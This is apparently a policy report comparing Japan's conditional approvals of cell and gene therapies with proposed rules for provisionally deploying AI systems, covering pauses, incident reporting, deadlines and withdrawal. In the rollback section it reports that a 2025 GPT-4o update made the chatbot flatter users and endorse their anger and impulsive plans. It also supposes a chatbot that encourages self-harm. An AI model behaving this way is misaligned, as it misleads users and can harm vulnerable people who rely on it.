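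Chugai Pharmaceutical, a Japanese subsidiary of Roche, received conditional approval on 13 May 2025, for three years instead of the usual seven. The approval covers patients aged three to seven who can walk and have no antibodies against the virus. The regulators already knew that a patient abroad had died of acute liver failure. The immune system can react to the virus shell and damage the liver, so the label carried a warning from the start. But according to PMDA's *Summary of Investigation Results* (2025), an infection might also have killed that patient, and the reviewers had no autopsy results when they decided.

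A month after the approval, on 16 June, Chugai's *Roche Announces New Safety Information of Elevidys for Non-Ambulatory Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2025) reported a second death from liver failure abroad. Both patients had lost the ability to walk, so neither could have received Elevidys under the Japanese approval. Two days later Chuikyo, the council that advises on insurance prices, paused its coverage talks, according to Jiho's *Japan Puts a Hold on Coverage Discussions for Elevidys over Safety Concerns*. In July Chugai said it would defer supplying the product, according to Jiho's *Chugai to Defer Domestic Supply of Elevidys amid Safety Review* (2025).

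The conditional approval stayed valid through both steps, so Chugai could legally have sold Elevidys. But hardly any family could pay for it without insurance, so the pause in the coverage talks blocked sales in practice. The council could act within days because it did not have to prove that Elevidys had caused the deaths. An AI regulator could use public purchasing in the same way, by suspending new contracts while it investigates.

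MHLW's *Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Safety Information No. 426* (2026) describes a label revision of 28 August 2025. Under the revised label, doctors should perform specified liver tests and scans and postpone treatment if they find anything abnormal. The autopsy findings on the first patient, which had arrived by then, led to a further warning about infections, which the steroids given to protect the liver can make more likely.

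The coverage talks were set to resume in October, according to Jiho headlines. In November an expert subcommittee approved arrangements under which the Japanese Society of Child Neurology certifies each hospital and a panel of specialists advises doctors online. Each hospital must have a partner with liver specialists able to treat children. Chugai launched Elevidys on 20 February 2026, nine months after the approval (Chugai, 2026). The argument over pricing rules caused part of the delay.

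The pause was easy to impose because Chugai had not yet sold Elevidys to anyone in Japan. But some patients may have lost their chance to receive it. If one boy in 5,000 is born with Duchenne, about 60 boys in Japan turned eight during those nine months and became too old for the product. Nobody knows yet whether it would have helped them.

#### Rare harms that one country cannot see

Chugai expects sales to peak in 2026 at about 12 billion yen, or about 40 patients at the list price, according to the business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026). If one in 500 treated patients died of liver failure, there would be a 92 per cent chance of seeing no such death among those 40. Japan has about 400 boys with the disease in the eligible age group, and even if doctors treated all of them, there would be a 45 per cent chance of seeing no such death.

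Following every patient in Japan is therefore a poor way to find a harm this rare. Japan learned of it because the company had to pass on reports from abroad. Likewise, a clinic that uses a diagnostic aid on a few thousand people is unlikely to find a rare harm by following them. A regulator should require the developer to report serious incidents from every country where it offers the same model, and to warn every customer.

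By 17 June 2026 more than ten patients in Japan had received Elevidys, and Chugai said treatment was going smoothly. The same day a leading paediatric neurologist said full approval would need more safety data, according to Jiho's *Elevidys Needs More Safety Data to Support Full Approval* (2026). Chugai has until 12 May 2028 to apply for full approval, and a quarter of that three-year period had passed before the first sale.

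Toyo Keizai also reports that hospitals lose more money the more patients they treat, because managing the side effects costs so much. A hospital losing money this way has a reason to check less, although the safety plan depends on its checks. Clinics that have to review an AI system's mistakes should be paid for the time.

In November 2025, after two deaths, the FDA added its most prominent safety warning to the Elevidys label and limited the therapy to patients aged four and over who can walk. Japan had always excluded patients who cannot walk, which protected them before anyone knew how serious the danger was.

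### Akuugo and the ban on shipping

Akuugo consists of bone marrow cells from healthy donors, which surgeons inject into the brain to treat lasting paralysis after an injury. An expert panel shelved its decision in March 2024 because of concerns about quality, according to headlines from Jiho. MHLW approved Akuugo on 31 July 2024 but did not let its maker, SanBio, ship any until it had shown that cells from its commercial process matched those used in the clinical trial, and then obtained the ministry's approval for a change to its licence.

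SanBio made three more batches after the approval. One failed its specification test, and PMDA blacked out the cause in its published report. SanBio compared the other two, and a batch made during the original review, with three batches from the trial. Some measurements tended to be higher in the commercial cells, but PMDA concluded that the differences were unlikely to affect efficacy or safety. MHLW lifted the ban on 8 December 2025, 16 months after the approval. SanBio launched Akuugo in May 2026 and expected the first treatment in October.

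This condition had much more force than the follow-up duty on HeartSheet, which Terumo could sell for years while its study fell behind. SanBio could not sell Akuugo until it met the condition, so it had a strong reason to hurry, and its delays exposed no patient to cells that might differ from the tested ones. But patients waited a long time, and SanBio, a small company, went a long time without income. This kind of condition also has to be one the maker can meet without treating patients. SanBio could compare batches in a laboratory, but it cannot prove there that Akuugo reduces paralysis.

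PMDA's review of Akuugo also left open a new question about tumour risk. SanBio found that the gene it inserts into the cells had probably become part of their DNA, which could in theory cause tumours. PMDA saw no sign of tumours in the earlier studies and accepted SanBio's plan to monitor patients for them after launch. A ban on shipping would not have helped, because a tumour might take years to appear.

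For AI, the equivalent condition is that the version going live must reproduce the results of the version the developer tested, on the customer's own equipment and cases, before anyone uses it. Developers can usually check this in days. Other conditions that can be checked before launch include a working off switch, a log that staff can read and a named person who handles complaints.

The seven years Japan allows for proving that the product works had also been running since July 2024. By October 2026, 26 of the 84 months had passed, almost a third. A better rule would start the period with the first patient or user. A maker would then gain nothing by delaying its launch, since it would have no sales in the meantime.

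### Harm that clinics do not report

A regulator can pause a product quickly only if somebody tells it about the harm. On 19 November 2026, MHLW ordered ICVS Tokyo Clinic, in Tokyo's Chiyoda ward, to suspend a treatment for advanced cancer that uses two kinds of immune cells. The law required the clinic to report several serious illnesses that the treatment may have caused, but it had not done so. MHLW learned of them through its public tip-off page, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). MHLW has not published how many patients fell ill or what happened to them.

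The clinic worked under the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine, the separate law for treatments that doctors offer outside the approval system. The Act requires a clinic to report suspected harm to the committee that reviewed its treatment plan and, for the more serious kinds, to the health minister. The minister can order an immediate stop before anyone knows the cause. A clinic that disobeys faces up to three years in prison for those responsible, a fine of up to three million yen, or both. The news site lists the main orders so far:

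| Order | What had happened | How the ministry learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2024, Tokyo | Two patients in hospital with serious infections | The clinic reported it |
| 13 March 2026, Tokyo | A patient died on 10 March after falling ill during treatment | The clinic reported it the next day |
| 21 April 2026, Fukuoka | At least five patients ill in May 2023, one or more in hospital | Inspectors found it |
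| 19 November 2026, Tokyo | Several serious illnesses | A tip-off |

The ministry stopped one treatment within three days of a clinic reporting a death. The Fukuoka clinic did not report harm, and patients went on receiving its treatment for almost three years. The clinic gave the treatment once more after the ministry had twice asked it to stop. Unreported harm appears in the table only if it later came to light, so we cannot tell from the table how many clinics have failed to report harm.

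Makers of conditionally approved products are easier to supervise, because they must follow every patient and report to the ministry each year. With AI, though, the people closest to the harm, such as a clinic's managers, could also lose income or face a lawsuit if they report it. If the software wrongly clears a patient who dies at home a month later, the developer's logs will not show the death. An AI regulator should therefore have ways to find harm without relying on the operator: a tip-off page open to staff and patients, the right to inspect without notice, and random checks of cases against later health records.

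### When the deadline arrives

If an approval has an expiry date, the company must act to keep it. Otherwise the regulator must make the case for withdrawal, deal with the company's lawyers and tell patients that their treatment is ending.

In the United States, withdrawing a drug can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a larger trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

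No conditional approval in Japan has yet ended simply because its time limit expired. All three makers whose limits expired had applied for full approval, which keeps a product on sale during the review. HeartSheet stayed on sale for ten months past its deadline, Collategene for three and Stemirac for almost eleven. So far the time limit has served as a filing deadline without limiting how long an unproven product stays in use.

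The overrun did little harm with cell therapies because few patients received them, but it would do more with software. If a chatbot reached its deadline with 100,000 users and grew by 10 per cent a month, then over a ten-month review almost 160,000 more people would join a service that nobody had shown to work. Closing the service to new users from the deadline until the decision would prevent this without cutting off existing users. It would also remove the reason to file at the last moment.

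Extensions weaken a deadline because companies can plan for them. HeartSheet got its extension because recruitment was slow, an excuse few AI developers could use. If an outcome takes time to appear, the developer knows this when it designs the study, so the regulator can set the right date at the start and refuse to move it unless something unforeseen happens.

#### Neuronata-R: twelve years on condition

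South Korea approved Neuronata-R in 2014 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and usually kills within a few years. The product consists of stem cells from the patient's own bone marrow, which doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord. The main evidence came from a randomised trial of 64 patients, in which treated patients lost function more slowly than controls over several months. The controls received no placebo injection, so patients and their families knew who had been treated. The regulator made the approval conditional on a phase III trial.

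The company, CorestemChemon, disclosed in December 2024 that the phase III trial had missed its primary endpoint, a combined measure of function and survival. The trial was placebo-controlled, making it a fairer test than the earlier one. The company pointed to better results in some subgroups, but these are weak evidence once the main comparison has failed, because among many subgroups a few will look good by chance. The company's report of the failure is credible because it had every reason to prefer a better result.

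Neuronata-R is nevertheless still on the market. On 19 July 2026 CorestemChemon's *Neuronata-R retains conditional approval in South Korea* (2026) announced that patients would keep their access. The announcement presents this as good news for patients, and a regulator may well hesitate to take a treatment away from people who have few others. But patients with ALS have little time, and repeated spinal injections take up some of it. Under Japan's limits, even with the longest extension, the company would have had to apply for full approval by 2024 and show that its product worked.

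### One trial and three verdicts

The decision to confirm a product can also be wrong, and it can depend heavily on which regulator makes it. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States reached three different decisions on Elevidys after the same phase III trial, EMBARK, which missed its primary endpoint but had better results on some secondary measures. Europe's medicines agency advised against even conditional approval, and the European Commission agreed in September 2025. Japan granted conditional approval, and the United States gave full approval for patients who can walk.

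According to PMDA's account of the American decision, the FDA's review team had concluded that the data did not demonstrate a benefit in any group of patients. The director of the responsible FDA centre overruled the team because he found the results on movement sufficient. He had also overruled it in 2023, when the FDA first allowed the product onto the market.

A director may be right to overrule a team, and the secondary results could reflect a real benefit. But it is now hard to settle the matter with EMBARK, because the boys on placebo received Elevidys after a year and any longer comparison has to use external controls. Chugai must confirm long-term efficacy for Japan by 2028, and part of its evidence will probably be open to the same doubts as any non-randomized comparison.

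AI regulators will face similar pressure when a popular system has a mixed result. The regulator should set the criterion for success before the study and publish the reviewers' opinion if a senior official departs from it. It should confirm the system only for the users and tasks in the study. Evidence that a diagnostic aid helped nurses in city clinics does not show that it will help untrained volunteers in villages.

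### Removing a product that people rely on

HeartSheet was easy to withdraw because it had few patients and no hospital had organised its work around it. By 22 July 2024, three days after the expert committee rejected it, Terumo had plans to end sales, according to headlines listed with Jiho's *Chuikyo Agrees to Vet Conditional Scheme for Regenerative Medicine*. Withdrawal changed nothing for patients who had already received the sheets, since the cells had been on their hearts for months or years.

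#### Rollback and dependence

The provider of a hosted AI service can withdraw a model from all its users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI could restore the previous version because it had kept it ready. It began on 28 April and took about a day.

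OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small live comparison liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. Like SanBio, it had a gate before release, but that gate included no test for flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

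OpenAI found it harder to retire GPT-4o. When it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, and some described the older model as a friend or a support in a crisis. Within a day, OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying customers, and it then remained available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

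Such protests show that withdrawing a product can hurt its users, especially people with depression who lose a chatbot they talk to every night. They do not show that the product helps, since users had also liked the flattering update in its live test. If a study finds that a mental health chatbot does not work, its maker should close it to new users at once, give current users several weeks' notice, and help them find a therapist or a proven app. If the chatbot encourages self-harm, the maker must shut it down the same day and have staff ready to answer its users.

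Professionals can also become dependent on a tool. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish centres that had started to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres adopted the software and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain the drop. If AI use did cause the drop, removing a failed tool would leave patients worse off for a while than if the clinic had never bought it. Clinics on provisional tools should keep doing a share of their work without them, which would also provide a comparison group.

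#### Models that nobody can recall

Users of open-weight models run their own copies of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were building on Chinese open-weight models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and said removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

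The chairs were arguing for a ban, and "years" may be too long an estimate for a company that can swap one model for another behind the same interface. The estimate is more plausible for a company that has trained the model further on its own data, adapted its other software to the model's behavior and tested the whole system for safety, because it would have to repeat most of that work.

The developer can do little, since it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. Publishing weights is like infusing Elevidys in that it cannot be undone, so the evidence about harm has to be stronger beforehand. But an infusion affects only one patient, whereas people can copy a model without limit. A regulator can still act against those who use the model, for instance by ordering hospitals to stop running one that failed its study. To do that, it has to know which hospitals run the model, which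 is another reason to register every organisation that offers it to patients.

### Which incident rules already apply to AI

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure has failed or the harm is widespread. If the system does not comply with the Act, the company must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Organisations that see a serious risk in a high-risk system they use must suspend it and tell the supplier.

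| Rules | Who must report | Who can order a stop | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: regenerative medical products | The maker, doctors and pharmacists | Health minister | Yes |
| Japan: cell treatments in clinics | The clinic's manager | Health minister | Yes |
| EU: high-risk AI systems | The supplier | National authorities | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | European Commission | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 |

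The gap is smaller for medical AI, because the EU's device rules already require makers to report deaths and serious injuries. Makers of systems that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims have no equivalent duty. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate when the government investigates an incident.

Requiring suppliers to report harm will not reveal that a product is useless. The AI Act defines a serious incident as death or serious damage to health, a breakdown of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A diagnostic aid that makes no difference to patients causes none of these, so its supplier has nothing to report and no authority has a reason to act. In Japan, by contrast, lack of proven benefit was enough to end HeartSheet's approval.

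A report also depends on someone linking the incident to the product. The 15-day period starts only once the supplier knows of an incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system played a part. The Tokyo clinic saw the sick patients directly and did not report them. A software company that never meets the patients will find it easier to conclude that something else was to blame. Since November 2025 the EU's AI Office has run an online channel for whistleblowers, which may matter as much as the formal duty to report.

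### Who acts on which trigger

A contract or licence for provisional deployment can settle in advance who must do what, so that no party can wait for another. For an AI system, the four triggers call for different actions:

| Trigger | Action | Responsible party | Current users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm that the system may have caused | Report within days, admit no new users, and restart only after testing a fix | Developer and operator report; regulator orders the pause | Move to the last safe version or to ordinary care |
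| Failed study | End provisional status and publish the result | Regulator decides; developer pays for the withdrawal | Receive notice and help with a replacement, unless the system is dangerous |
| Missed deadline with no adequate study | Permission ends on the date, without a further decision | Developer shuts the service; buyers stop paying | The same as after a failed study |
| Successful study | Confirm the system for the tasks and users studied, and lift the limit on numbers | Regulator, by criteria fixed before the study | Keep access, while the developer goes on reporting incidents |
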